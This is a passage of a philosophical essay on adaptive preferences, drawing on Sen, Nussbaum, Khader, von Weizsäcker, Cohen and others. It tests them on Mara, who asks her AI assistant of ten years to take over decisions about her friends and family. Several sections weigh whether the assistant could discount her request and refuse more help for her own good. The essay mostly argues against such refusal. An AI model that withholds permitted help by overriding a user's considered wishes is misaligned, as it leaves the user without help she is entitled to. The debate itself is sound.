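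Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted Galbraith's facts but denied that they showed anything about how important wants are. Our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, he wrote, and we learn to desire the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. Hayek would not have had his taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope if they had not written their novels, and schools deliberately teach children to like poetry. If a want mattered less because the process of satisfying it had created it, he argued, literature and all the other arts would be of little value.

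His reply applies to people as well as books. Mara wants to see her friends because she has enjoyed spending time with them, so their company created the want that it satisfies. The same is true of whatever affection she has for her brother. If a rule discounted her wish to hand over decisions about these people because earlier help had produced it, the rule would also discount her wish to see them at all.

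Galbraith could answer that a reader of Austen gains something new, while a squirrel on a wheel (another of his comparisons) only keeps up with motion it causes itself. That difference is real, but the want has the same origin in both cases, so we would have to look at what more help did for Mara's life to decide whether it was like the novels or like the wheel.

Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with many others and the example of other people would soon offset any single producer's pressure. Mara has less protection, because a single assistant has handled her letters and money for ten years. If it also took over her friendships, it would come between her and the people whose example might offset its influence. But Hayek was talking about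 someone who sets out to determine another person's wants, and an assistant that simply did its job well for a decade has not done that.

### Preferences a person would keep

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks critics of adaptive preferences focus too much on how those preferences form. As Breakey explains, Bruckner cares less about whether a person acquired her preference autonomously than about whether she could autonomously keep it. He considers the preference rational if she would endorse it on examining it. He starts by presuming that adaptive preferences are rational, partly because people's preferences in general are sensitive to their past choices.

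Breakey describes a preference with a much worse origin than Mara's. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis, and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game for the exercise, the competition and her own skill. Stopping her from playing would harm her, however badly her parents behaved. Her case refutes the simple idea that a bad process always produces a preference that others may set aside. It doesn't refute Colburn, because her reasons for playing aren't hidden and hold up well when she thinks about them.

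On Bruckner's view, the assistant should presume that Mara's request is rational unless it has reason to think she would disown it on reflection. This test depends heavily on what counts as reflection. People will endorse almost anything after a moment's thought, but no actual preference will pass the test if Mara must first know everything about both ways of living.

A person can also endorse a preference for a reason whose meaning has changed for them. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that this mistake makes some adaptive preferences irrational. Suppose Mara has always thought that a good sister looks after her brother. Ten years ago, this meant visiting him when he was low, but now it means that somebody answers his messages. She can approve of handing him over to the assistant without noticing that she has given up the idea she is appealing to. This error can occur without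 frustration or hidden influence, so it could affect preferences formed in comfort as easily as any others. To detect it, the assistant would need to know what Mara used to mean, and it has ten years of her letters to consult.

Reflection also has to start from the tastes a person has at the time. Mara now finds family decisions tedious, and if she weighs the matter carefully, she will count the tedium as a reason to hand them over. If she had never had an assistant, she might have weighed it just as carefully and reached the opposite view.

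### When each way of living suits those who are used to it

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has worked out this problem formally. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, defines adaptive preferences much more broadly than Elster. Let *x* and *y* be two situations. A person's tastes are adaptive if the following holds for every such pair:

If she prefers *x* to *y* when her tastes are adapted to *y*, she also prefers *x* to *y* when they are adapted to *x*.

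Under von Weizsäcker's definition of adaptive preferences, someone living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she has moved there and got used to it. He also calls this "preference conservatism", because people value their present situation more highly than they would if they were in a different one. Tastes that never change also satisfy the definition, so meeting it doesn't discredit a preference.

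The definition allows a case in which people used to *x* prefer *x* and people used to *y* prefer *y*. The invented ratings below show how this could happen with preferences about help. Each row shows the ratings Mara would give if she were used to the arrangement named on the left. "Everything" means letters, money, friends and family.

| Used to | Little help | Letters and money | Everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
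| Little help | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Letters and money | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Everything | 2 | 5 | 8 |

If Mara is used to little help, she prefers it to having the assistant do everything, by 6 to 3. If she is used to having everything done, she prefers that, by 8 to 2. The numbers only rank the options within a row, so 8 being more than 6 does not show that "everything" is better. Von Weizsäcker thinks ratings made with different tastes cannot be compared. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he called choosing between two such states "not really feasible". In 2013 he asked whether the right policy would then be to tell everyone to stay where they are, and replied that economists have always hoped to do better.

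Approval after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change was good. If the assistant takes over Mara's friendships and she says a year later that she is delighted, she would probably have said so whether or not the change was good for her. If it had made her do everything herself, she might now be delighted with that. Suppose that 90 per cent of people later approve of a change that was good for them, and 80 per cent approve of one that was bad for them. A helper who began with even odds that a change was good should raise the chance to only about 53 per cent after hearing the person approve. Regret would be more informative, because people tend to come to like what they have, and it would lower the chance to about 33 per cent. Richard Holton describes the extreme case in his preface to *Sour Grapes*. If people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them,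 so we could not decide what to do by aiming to satisfy them.

However, Mara's request comes before the change, which makes it better evidence than her later gratitude would be. She is used to help with letters and money and wants more help, even though habit should incline her to keep things as they are. In the table, she prefers "everything" to "letters and money" both before and after the change. The tie is between "everything" and the life she led before she had an assistant.

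Von Weizsäcker thinks that a series of steps can break such ties. Starting from little help, Mara would welcome help with letters and money (7 against 6), and once used to that, she would welcome help with everything (again 7 against 6). She would never want to reverse either step. He calls such a sequence an improvement path, and proves that, under certain assumptions, no improvement path can lead people with adaptive tastes back to where they started. If an improvement path leads from one situation to another but none leads back, he counts the second situation as superior in a certain sense.

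By this standard, having everything done is better for Mara than having little help. But when she first engaged the assistant, she rated that outcome at 3, well below the life she already had. Anyone who fears that comfort stunts people will think the path shows how it happens, with Mara welcoming each step. Her tastes count at every stage under this standard, but premise 2 gives a reason to doubt the later ones. Von Weizsäcker also assumes that people always prefer more of every good, which is hard to grant when the question is whether someone can have too much help.

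### What the formation tests can establish

The tests that don't discredit ordinary tastes apply to few preferences formed in comfort. Elster's test requires a frustrated desire, Enoch's requires an injustice, and Colburn's requires an influence that could not work if it were disclosed. The assistant might find one of these in Mara's past, or find that she has changed the meaning of her own reasons, but it could not infer any of them from her comfort or from the ten years.

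Broader tests do cover Mara's request, because it formed largely unnoticed and the process that satisfies it may also have created it. But the same is true of a taste for novels or a fondness for old friends, and even of a preference for managing alone. Before she had an assistant, Mara may have liked making her own decisions partly because she had always had to make them. If the assistant gave less weight to every preference formed this way, it would discount her earlier preference for independence along with her present request, and would have no more reason to refuse the help than to give it.

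Even a test that picked out the right preferences might not give the assistant permission to override them. Von Weizsäcker compares a free choice to a secret ballot, which counts regardless of the voter's reasons. Someone who votes as her parents did, without much thought, may be a poor judge of the candidates, but nobody may throw away her ballot for that reason.

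## Whether such wants damage the life of the person who has them

A flourishing test judges a preference by how it affects the life of the person who has it. If letting an assistant decide about her friends would leave Mara lonely, that is a reason to doubt her request, even if nothing was wrong with how she came to want it. This test has less trouble with ordinary tastes than formation tests do, because a taste such as a love of Jane Austen rarely damages anyone's life. But applying the test requires an account of a good life, which Mara may not share.

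### Khader's case against autonomy tests

The philosopher Serene Khader developed a flourishing test while working on how aid agencies should respond to poor women who seem to accept their deprivation. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, Khader (2009) argued that defining adaptive preferences as those people do not form autonomously picks out the wrong preferences and gives agencies poor practical guidance. She saw the appeal of this rival definition, which would let an agency question only how a woman came to have a preference, without calling her values wrong. But she concluded that agencies need a theory of the good.

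Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, illustrates the first complaint with female genital cutting. One woman may want to undergo it and another may want to avoid it, though neither has thought about it. A test of how carefully people form their preferences treats the two alike, but only the first woman's preference would worry an aid worker. A third woman may think hard and choose cutting because she cannot marry without it and has no other route to economic security. Her choice could pass the test and still be troubling.

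Khader also objects to the assumption behind autonomy tests that people with adaptive preferences reflect on their behaviour less than everyone else does. She calls it "dangerous and unwarranted". A mother who eats last so that her sons can eat first may have thought about it more than the adviser who wants her to stop. However, a diagnosis can be insulting, or of little use to an aid agency, and still be true. Picking out the wrong preferences is a more serious fault, because the main purpose of a test is to identify which preferences are adaptive.

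Begon thinks both sides are partly right because they are asking different questions. A preference can be a poor guide to a person's own interests or to what justice owes her. A disabled student may sensibly decide against university because the universities open to her treat disabled people badly. Her choice serves her interests as things stand, but it does not show that the universities are treating her fairly. For questions about a person's own interests, Begon keeps Colburn's test, which checks for influences that could not work if the person knew of them.

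Sen and Nussbaum's examples are persuasive largely because they raise a question of justice. Jayamma has a claim to equal pay whether or not more money would make her happier. Mara has no such claim, so the only question is whether the arrangement she wants would be good for her, which is much harder for someone else to judge with confidence.

### Khader's definition applied to Mara

In her 2011 book, Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that do not support basic flourishing, and would not have been formed by that person in conditions that do. Khader also gives a forward-looking version of the last requirement, in which we believe the person might change her mind if she examined the preference and experienced better conditions. Khader keeps her idea of flourishing vague and minimal, and leaves helpers and the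 people concerned to fill it in together. She avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preferences, because she does not want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

The malnourished women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh fit the definition well, since they began to demand better conditions once they had learned from a government programme what was possible.

Whether Mara's request conflicts with her flourishing depends on what would happen if the assistant agreed. It might choose well among her invitations and remember birthdays, so that she sees her friends more often. Or it might settle a quarrel in her name that she needed to settle herself. Her brother may care more about her having decided to visit than about the visit itself, and he could reasonably feel cheated if he learned that software had decided for her.

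Even so, Mara's life might stay well above any minimum despite a hurt brother and a few lost friends. The word "basic" keeps the definition from covering everyone who could be living better. A critic of comfort could drop the word, but then the definition's first condition would also apply to a man who watches television when he could be learning Italian.

Khader warns helpers not to overlook trade-offs between different parts of a good life. A woman who has unprotected sex with her husband may know the risk of HIV and accept it because she could lose her income or be physically harmed if she refused. Her choice doesn't show indifference to her health. Mara's choice is far less grim, but she too may be giving up one good for another. She might want somebody else to deal with invitations so that she can spend her evenings practising the cello.

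What Mara would have wanted in better conditions depends on what those conditions are. With the same income and no assistant, she might never have thought of asking, though if a sensible aunt had lived next door, she might have left half these decisions to her. It is easier to test what Mara would want in future, since she could run her own affairs for three months and then say whether she still wants to hand over the rest. But people tend to prefer what they are used to, so a change of mind would not show which opinion was better.

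### Material and wider readings of bad conditions

Khader's second condition causes the most difficulty. On a material reading, conditions support flourishing if they include things like enough food, physical safety, schooling, legal rights and an adequate income. Mara has all of these, so her preference did not form in bad conditions and Khader's definition does not apply to it, however the request would affect her life.

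The material reading fits the cases Khader was writing about and is easy to check. But it oddly implies that an heir had a good upbringing even if his parents and staff have made every decision for him since birth and at forty he cannot say what he would like for lunch. A capability theorist can hardly accept that, since Sen treats income as only a means to a good life.

On a wider reading, conditions are bad if they leave a person passive, even when she has everything money can buy. The heir's upbringing then counts as bad, and Mara's conditions might too, since she has had an assistant write her letters and manage her money for ten years. But the critic has to explain why passivity is bad. She cannot say it is bad because it leads to requests like Mara's, since she is using the bad conditions to help show what is wrong with the request. She might say that passivity makes people unhappy,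 but Mara is not complaining. So the critic will probably have to say that an active life is better for people whether or not they want one.

That claim is a form of perfectionism, the view that some things are good for people whatever they think about them. Many people reject this particular version. A monk who has promised obedience lets his abbot decide where he lives and how he spends his day, and he may regard that promise as the best thing he ever did. Someone else may think her research is her only real work and gladly leave every other decision to her husband. To count these lives as defective, the critic must defend a theory that the people living them would dispute.

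Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, explains why this matters even if nobody forces the monk to leave his monastery. She distinguishes two kinds of respect: letting people live by their own convictions, and recognizing them as authorities on their own good. A government that officially endorsed a list of what makes a life truly human could show the first kind by leaving everyone free to ignore the list. But it would still treat those who disagreed, however carefully they had thought about it, as people who did not understand their own lives.

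Terlazzo's complaint is about governments, and she allows that individuals may think each other mistaken about what is good. So a friend can tell Mara that she is making a mistake without wronging her. It is less clear what an AI assistant may do, especially if one company's assistant applies a single view of the good life to millions of customers.

### Practical reason, control and habit

Nussbaum's list of central capabilities may give the critic some support that depends less on praising activity for its own sake. The list includes practical reason, the ability to form an idea of what is good and to think critically about how to plan one's life. A person who leaves every decision to an assistant does not seem to use this ability much.

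But Nussbaum's list is a list of capabilities, and Mara may be like the voter who lives beside a polling station and stays at home. If she can take back any decision whenever she likes, she still has the capability to plan her life, and handing decisions over is one way to use it. Terlazzo constructs a definition to fit Nussbaum's respect for choice, under which a preference is adaptive if a person fails to want something on the list and formed this attitude without the capability for it. Mara has had the capability to plan her life throughout the ten years, so her request would not reflect an adaptive preference.

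Nussbaum's distinction between kinds of capability gives the critic a better argument. Nearly all children are born with the potential to learn to read, but they need lessons to develop the ability itself, which Nussbaum calls an internal capability. Someone may, like the heir, have money, rights and free time but lack the developed ability to plan. This suggests an interpretation between the material and wider ones, on which conditions are bad if an important ability withers in them or never develops. The critic need only say that Mara is worse off if she can no longer exercise her judgment about friends, not that she ought to exercise it. The monk might accept that, since his obedience means more to him if he could have lived otherwise.

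Control over one's environment is also on the list, but it covers less than its name suggests. Its political half concerns taking part in political decisions, and its material half concerns property and work. Deciding whether to visit a brother falls under neither. The material half may apply to something Mara has already handed over. She owns her money, but if she no longer knows which accounts she has or how to give an instruction about them, her control has become rather formal, and Nussbaum insists that a merely formal right is not a capability. (A third item, affiliation, is closer to the new request, because it includes being able to imagine another person's situation and show concern for them.)

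Nussbaum also mentions unreflective habit among the things that can distort what people want. This is the closest she comes to describing Mara, who may hand over her friendships because she is used to handing things over. But habit can also distort what people want when they are used to doing everything themselves. A man who has always ironed his own shirts may refuse help even after arthritis has made ironing painful. Habit is therefore a reason to ask Mara whether she has thought about her request, and if she has, the request is no longer unreflective.

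Nussbaum acknowledges that her idea of practical reason is demanding and emphasizes critical thinking more than many people's actual reasoning does. If the critic required everyone to reason this way about their friends, a great many people who have never had a servant would fail too.

### Delegation and the loss of an ability

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* distinguishes rational delegation from preference inversion. In rational delegation, a person prefers help because the helper has some advantage at the task, and she either keeps the ability to do it herself or accurately recognizes what she has given up. In preference inversion, she wants to keep delegating, can no longer do the task to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss of ability. Unless all three conditions hold at once, the paper considers her preference for help "efficiency, not pathology".

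A driver who always follows her satnav but could still find her way with a map is delegating rationally. So is a driver who couldn't use a map, if she knows this and thinks relying on the satnav is worthwhile. A driver has an inverted preference only if she would be lost without the satnav but insists she would be fine.

Mara might have a preference inversion about her letters. The assistant could find out by asking her to write a difficult letter herself and compare it with those she wrote ten years ago. If she cannot do it and sees no difference, all the criteria are met. Her new request, to stop making decisions about friends and family, cannot yet be a preference inversion, because she has been making those decisions all along and presumably still can. It could become one after several years of the assistant making them for her.

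The criteria are harder to apply to friendship than to navigation. There is no agreed standard for deciding whether to end a quarrel, and plenty of people who have never delegated anything do it badly. "Discounts" is also ambiguous, because Mara may fail to notice that she has lost something, or she may notice and not care much. If not caring much also counts, the critic is once again telling her how much the loss should matter. The definition also leaves out the heir, who never had the ability in question, because it applies only to people who have lost one.

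The distinction is an untested theoretical proposal, but the paper cites some evidence that abilities fade. After several months of routine work with AI, doctors performing colonoscopies without it detected fewer adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. People who relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory when they navigated without it, and a follow-up three years later had consistent results. Neither study randomly assigned people to use the technology, so something else may explain part of the decline. Both studies concern only lost ability, while preference inversion also requires that people want to carry on and deny the loss.

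The paper's model predicts that performance without help will hold up for a long time and then drop sharply, at a point that differs from person to person. If skills simply decay, performance should worsen roughly in step with how much a person has delegated. Researchers could test this, and a steady decline at every level of delegation would count against the model. They would have to follow individuals, because an average of many sharp drops at different times can look like a gentle slope. If the model is right, we can't tell from the ten years alone whether Mara's skill with money is nearly intact or nearly gone.

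Losing a skill does not always do much damage either. People relearn things much faster than they first learned them, and according to the paper, the same should be true of skills lost through delegation. The danger, it argues, lies in situations that leave no time for relearning. If Mara forgot how to choose between two dinner invitations, she could relearn it in a month or so. But if her brother were in intensive care and his doctors needed to know by the evening what he would have wanted, she would not have a month to get to know him again.

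### Lives that include a great deal of help

Much of the worry about comfort assumes that people who need a lot of help have lives that are going badly. Disabled people have good reason to distrust that assumption. Begon describes growing evidence that they rate their own welfare no lower than non-disabled people do, and sometimes higher. Researchers call this the "disability paradox" because it so surprises non-disabled people, many of whom think of becoming disabled as one of the worst things that could happen to them.

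It is easy to explain the evidence away as adaptive preferences, since disabled people could have grown content with bad lives. Elizabeth Barnes, who took up the question in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), has warned that misapplied versions of this idea "can simply entrench pre-existing biases". Some people reply that it is common sense that disability makes a life worse. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's answer that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight.

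The objection counts heavily against the wider reading if "passivity" just means receiving a lot of help. A woman may need an aide to dress her, cook for her and drive her to work, and still run a law firm. Anyone who inferred from her hours of help that her life was stunted would be badly wrong. Khader warns aid workers against the same mistake, confusing an unfamiliar way of flourishing with a failure to flourish. So ten years of help with letters and money do not show that anything is wrong with Mara's life.

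Mara's new request differs from the lawyer's case because she wants the assistant to make the decisions, while the lawyer's aide only carries them out. Begon limits her discussion to impairments that do not in themselves undermine a person's capacity for autonomous agency, so her argument does not cover how well a life goes when somebody else makes the decisions in it. Many people with severe cognitive impairments depend on others in this way, and it would be rash to assume that their lives are bad. But they have not given up an ability to decide, and Mara would be putting hers at risk.

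The point about outsiders still applies to Mara's request. People who have always managed their own friendships may picture life without those decisions as empty, just as sighted people may picture blindness as unending frustration. They imagine losing something they value and are used to, and they have little experience of what takes its place. Mara doesn't have that experience yet either, so her case is weaker than that of a disabled person describing a life they already lead. The best witnesses would be people who had lived under such an arrangement for years, although they too might approve of it only because they were used to it.

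Begon agrees with Sen and Nussbaum that people's satisfaction does not settle whether their wants harm them. To tell when satisfaction is unreliable, Barnes suggests looking for a clear disconnect between a preference and the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. If Mara said she was delighted to leave her brother to the assistant but slept badly whenever his name came up, there would be some reason to doubt her. Begon objects that women who have absorbed ordinary sexist expectations may show no such strain, and that people often feel anxious about things they really do want. Comfort makes the first problem worse because it is unlikely to make people anxious. The test could catch some bad requests, but a calm and contented Mara would pass it whether or not she was losing something important.

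### Whether the history of a wish adds anything

Dale Dorsey raises a more general objection, that adaptation is irrelevant. Whether handing over her friendships would harm Mara does not depend on whether ten years of comfort produced her wish to do it. Suppose a neighbour has never had money or an assistant, has always hated making decisions about people, and makes the same request on the first day somebody offers her help. If both women would lose the same friends, and they value those friends equally, the arrangement is as bad for the neighbour as for Mara.

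The objection holds on different views of what makes a life go well. If friendship is good for people regardless of what they want, losing friends is bad for both women, for reasons unrelated to either woman's past. If what is good for a person is getting what she wants most, both women benefit when the assistant agrees to help. Someone who holds the second view can still exclude certain wants, but needs a reason, and tests of how a want was formed provide few reasons that apply to wants formed in comfort without also applying to ordinary tastes.

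This is a serious problem for Premise 1, which relies on the conditions in which a preference formed to show that it is a poor guide. It is less of a problem for Khader's definition, because her first condition already states what is wrong with the preference. Her other two conditions separate the women in Andhra Pradesh from, for instance, a mountaineer who grew up with every advantage and knows that his next climb may kill him. His preference may be just as dangerous as theirs, but better conditions would not change it, and an aid programme has nothing to offer him. The history of the women's preferences helps to identify what might improve their lives.

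Rosa Terlazzo argues that a preference can be bad for a person to acquire and yet reflect what is good for her once she has it, because people can change so much that different things become good for them. The young Mara may have had the potential to become a lively correspondent, and perhaps it was a pity that she never did, but it doesn't follow that she should start writing her own letters at fifty. Begon discusses the similar case of a woman who gave up her dream of becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher had subtly undermined her. Like Amy the tennis player, she may by now have her own reasons for what she does. Even someone who would not endorse her original reasons may gain nothing by abandoning a plan of life she has followed for many years.

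Terlazzo's point makes the timing of Mara's request important. Help with letters and money may already suit her. Nobody else runs her friendships yet, but if the assistant agrees to, she may become a person who is used to that. Whether it would be good for her to become that person is still an open question. It will not be in five years, when the arrangement may well be the best one for the person she is by then. The critic's case is therefore stronger against a new kind of help than against help that somebody has long relied on.

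The assistant can also look to Mara's history for evidence of what the arrangement would do. It is a good sign if she had close friends throughout the twenty years her late husband kept the family diary, and a bad sign if she stopped seeing one group of friends soon after a colleague took over organizing their dinners. The most useful guide may be how closely she has followed her money since she handed it over. She may know roughly what she has and have overruled the assistant twice this year. But if she has no idea what she has and has not asked since the spring, there is some reason to expect that in a few years she would know as little about how her friends were.

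## Why correcting people towards less help is a different matter

Nussbaum concluded that Jayamma, the worker at the brick kiln, should have more than she had asked for. If Mara's assistant decides that ten years of comfort have made her request a poor guide to what is good for her, it will conclude that she should have less than she asks for. The reasoning is similar, but the consequences of a mistake are different.

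People can decline help they don't want, but they can't get help that others withhold just by consenting to it. Suppose the kiln's owner raised Jayamma's pay and she thought it improper for a woman to earn as much as a man. She could turn down the extra money, and the reformers would have wasted some effort and perhaps offended her. If the assistant wrongly refuses to deal with Mara's brother, Mara can't undo the refusal by giving her consent.

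### Offers, refusals and what a person can undo

The two corrections also differ in whether they go against what the person has said. Jayamma never asked for low pay, so raising it would not contradict anything she had said, whereas the assistant would be acting against Mara's request if it gave her less help.

The contrast has exceptions. A village cannot pipe clean water only to residents who want it, and a country with compulsory schooling does not let a ten-year-old opt out. When the correction is towards less help, Mara can get round a refusal by hiring a secretary, asking a friend what to do about her brother, or continuing to decide for herself. A hungry man has no such choice if the only relief office for miles turns him away. So the direction of a correction is only a rough guide to how easily the person can reverse the helper's mistake, which matters more.

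Refusing Mara's new request does nothing to her, in the sense that it leaves her with every option she had the day before. If the assistant stopped writing her letters, it would take away help she has arranged her life around. But the assistant's reason for refusing matters too. A man who won't write his friend's love letters because the job embarrasses him is acting on his own feelings. If he refuses because he thinks she ought to learn to write her own, he is being mildly paternalistic, though he may be right that she should.

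An offer also gives people experience of something new. The women in Andhra Pradesh could compare their village before and after the government programme. Mara learns much less from a refusal, because she already knows what it is like to manage her own friendships and has never tried the alternative.

### Demanding desires and the standard of living

Some of Sen's remarks can look like support for correcting comfortable people. In his Cambridge lectures, he listed people whom hardship had taught to desire little, including the slave, the destitute and the "tamed housewife". He said satisfying their "disciplined desires" is no sign of great success, and that we cannot treat it like satisfying the "confident and demanding desires of the better placed".

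The sentence is about what we can infer when people get what they want. A destitute man who hoped for a bowl of rice and got one has all he wished for, but nobody would say he is doing well. Better-off people appear only as a contrast, which suggests, if anything, that a satisfied desire is better evidence of a good life in their case, because they ask for more. Sen does not claim that getting what they ask for harms them.

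Sen's main worry was about comparing people. If a charity gave its money to whoever wanted it most intensely, timid people would lose out to confident ones, so the strength of a desire is an unfair measure of what somebody should get. But Mara is not competing with a poorer woman for the same money. Sen also accepted that desires are some evidence of what people value. In his view, it would be odd for Mara to say that she values something because she desires it, but her desire can give other people a reason to help her. He made an exception for things that a person wants but does not value, and would not value even on reflection. If Mara wanted to hand over her friendships but thought it a shabby way to treat her friends, her desire would count for less.

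Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, compared a grumbling rich man with a contented peasant. The rich man may well be less happy, but Sen denied that comparing their happiness is a way of comparing their standards of living. White (2013), in *Beyond the grumpy rich man and the happy peasant*, quotes a later version of the passage, in which Sen added that the rich man has the higher standard of living. Each man's standard of living depends on what he is able to do, and grumbling does not show that the rich man is able to do little.

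Sen gives a more extreme case in the same paper. Arguing against the view that poverty is only a matter of having less than others, he wrote that it would be absurd to call a man poor because he can buy only one Cadillac a day when his neighbours can buy two. The man may feel deprived and want the second car very badly, but he has no claim to public help with buying it. The example does not show that a second Cadillac would be bad for him, so it gives a car dealer no reason to refuse to sell him one.

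On Sen's own account, it is harder than this suggests to tell a demanding person from a deprived one. He took up Adam Smith's remark that an eighteenth-century Englishman needed leather shoes to appear in public without shame. Being able to avoid shame is the same capability everywhere, but it requires more possessions in a rich society than in a poor one. Likewise, a family without a car may be worse off where most families drive, because the bus service is likely to be bad. Peacock argues that Sen's approach therefore allows for an "affluent poor". The Cadillac owner might belong to this group if he could not appear among his neighbours without shame when he had only one new car a day, depending on which community we compare him with.

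Mara could be in a similar position. If all her friends' assistants arrange dinners with one another in seconds, and she answers invitations by hand on Sunday evening, she may find every table full. Her request would then be partly a response to how other people live, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to pampering.

White also thinks people's reports of how their lives are going deserve more attention than Sen's pair of characters suggests. Working in rural India, White and her colleagues asked people how confident they were that they could manage if someone fell ill, and whether they knew the kind of people who could help them get things done. She concludes that such answers are most useful when researchers take them on their own terms rather than as a substitute for facts about income or food. A rich man's grumbling may be good evidence that he has nobody to call in an emergency,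 even if it is poor evidence about his income.

### Expensive tastes and who pays for them

Even if demanding desires do not harm the people who have them, they may harm others. Zupancic's undergraduate thesis, *Universalizing Adaptive Preferences* (2021), extends the idea of adaptive preferences to privileged people. In her version of the fable, the fox has no great liking for grapes but eats them because they are within easy reach. She argues that privileged people's adaptive preferences tend to preserve their privileges, and that the people harmed are those who lack them. If she is right, the reason to resist such preferences has little to do with the good of the people who hold them.

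Philosophers have debated a similar question under the name of expensive tastes. In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagined a father dividing his wealth among his children, one of whom is a playboy with expensive tastes. If the father wants them all to be equally satisfied with their lives, the playboy may need the largest share. A society that aimed at equality of welfare would face the same difficulty. By the definition Arneson quotes in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*, it would keep transferring resources until no further transfer could make people's welfare more equal. Prospect's review of Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* recalls Sen's point that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do, so it takes more resources to make men as satisfied as women.

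Dworkin's main example is Louis, who has trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs to be as satisfied as other people are with ordinary food. Dworkin would refuse him a special allowance because he thinks egalitarians should not pay for expensive tastes. Cohen, in *Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, would also refuse, but because he thinks egalitarians should not pay for expensive tastes that people have chosen to develop. Arneson would instead equalize people's opportunities for welfare, which also denies Louis the money, because he had the opportunity to be content with less.

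None of the three philosophers refuses Louis because claret is bad for him. Cohen says explicitly that someone who cultivates an expensive taste need not deserve criticism, because whether he does so is his own business, but that nobody else has to "pick up the tab". On Dworkin's view, Louis may spend his entire fair share on claret. If claret were free and plentiful, all three would lose their reason for refusing him.

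This matters for Mara because an AI's help may cost very little. A human secretary who spends ten hours a week on Mara's family cannot spend those hours on anyone else's, and she may reasonably object to taking calls from Mara's brother at midnight. Software could do much of the same work for the price of some electricity. Mara also pays for her own assistant. The argument from cost therefore gives the assistant hardly any reason to refuse her, apart from any burden the arrangement might place on her friends and her brother.

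Cohen's version can even support a request for help from someone shaped by comfort. He contrasts Fred, who loves fishing and can afford it, with Paul, who loves photography and can't afford it. Paul could not help hating fishing, so Cohen would subsidize his photography. In general, Cohen would compensate people for disadvantages they could not have avoided. If they could now overcome such a disadvantage, he would pay for the effort, unless that costs more than compensating them.

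Suppose the heir whose parents and staff made every decision for him has lost his fortune. He did not choose to grow up unable to manage his affairs. A tutor could teach him to do so for £2,000, while a human secretary would cost £200 a month, or £72,000 over 30 years. (The sums here are invented and ignore inflation.) On Cohen's rule, he could ask for lessons but could not expect a secretary. If an AI could do the secretary's job for £5 a month, 30 years of help would cost £1,800, which is less than the lessons, so the rule would let him claim the help itself. Premise 1 treats an upbringing like his as a reason to give his request less weight, but on Cohen's rule it strengthens his claim.

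Someone who thinks the heir's life would go better if he could plan it himself might still want to pay for the lessons. But that is an argument about his flourishing, and the debate on expensive tastes doesn't support it.

Cohen also warns against inferring too much from what a person can do without help. He describes a man who moves his arms more easily than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards and needs expensive medicine to prevent it. Similarly, Mara may be capable of deciding whether to visit her brother and still lie awake for two nights each time she makes that decision. Her ability to decide would not show that she lacks a good reason to want help.

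### The claim that relief makes people want relief

Critics of poor relief have often complained about its cost to taxpayers and also claimed that it spoils the people who receive it. The second claim is the best-known argument for giving people less help for their own sake.

Alexis de Tocqueville visited England in 1833 and was struck that a sixth of the people in so rich a country lived on public charity, while much poorer countries seemed to have few paupers. Part of his explanation, in his *Memoir on Pauperism* (1835), resembles Adam Smith's remark about shoes. Where most people have good clothes and sound houses, he thought, they regard lacking them as a terrible misfortune, so a rich society tries to relieve hardships that a poor one would hardly notice.

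Tocqueville also believed that people are naturally inclined to idleness, and that they work either to survive or to live better. He thought the first motive moves most people and the second only a few. A legal right to relief removes the first, so he expected any permanent system of public charity to create an idle class living at the expense of those who worked. He accepted public help for infants, old people, the sick and the insane, and in sudden disasters.

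He had little evidence about whether the relief or the poverty came first. In *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963), the economic historian Mark Blaug argued that critics had the order wrong, and that parishes in the grain-growing counties topped up wages because pay was already low and winter work was scarce. The critics had won long before, in 1834, when Parliament rewrote the law so that able-bodied people would get help mainly in workhouses. Officials deliberately made these less attractive than the worst-paid job outside.

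The American political scientist Lawrence Mead made a more careful case in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986). He thought the permissiveness of American welfare was a bigger problem than its size. It gave people money and expected nothing back, although employers had jobs to offer, if not very good ones. Mead wanted the government to require claimants to work if they could, much as it requires everyone to pay taxes.

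Tocqueville said that recipients had stopped wanting to work, but Mead thought that most recipients shared the general belief in working for a living and failed to act on it. He thought a firm requirement would help them to live up to it. So he was siding with one of their wishes against their behaviour, not giving less weight to what they wanted. The closest equivalent for Mara would be if she had often said that she wanted to look after her own friendships and then asked the assistant to take over after one bad weekend, but she has never said that she wanted to look after them herself.

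In 1996 Congress tightened work requirements and limited most families to five years of federally funded cash assistance over a lifetime. There is now a good deal of evidence about whether help reduces work, but less about whether it changes what people want.

### What trials of cash and work requirements have found

*Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed seven randomized trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the payments discouraged adults from working. The payments ranged from about 4 to 20 per cent of household consumption. Most of the programmes required parents to send their children to school or to clinics as a condition of payment.

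A later trial in Kenya tested much longer support. Every adult in the villages studied by Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) received about 75 US cents a day, and some villages were promised the payments for twelve years. After about two years, people were working no less overall, though some had left their employers to work for themselves. A little money may let very poor people work more, by paying for a sewing machine or goods to sell.

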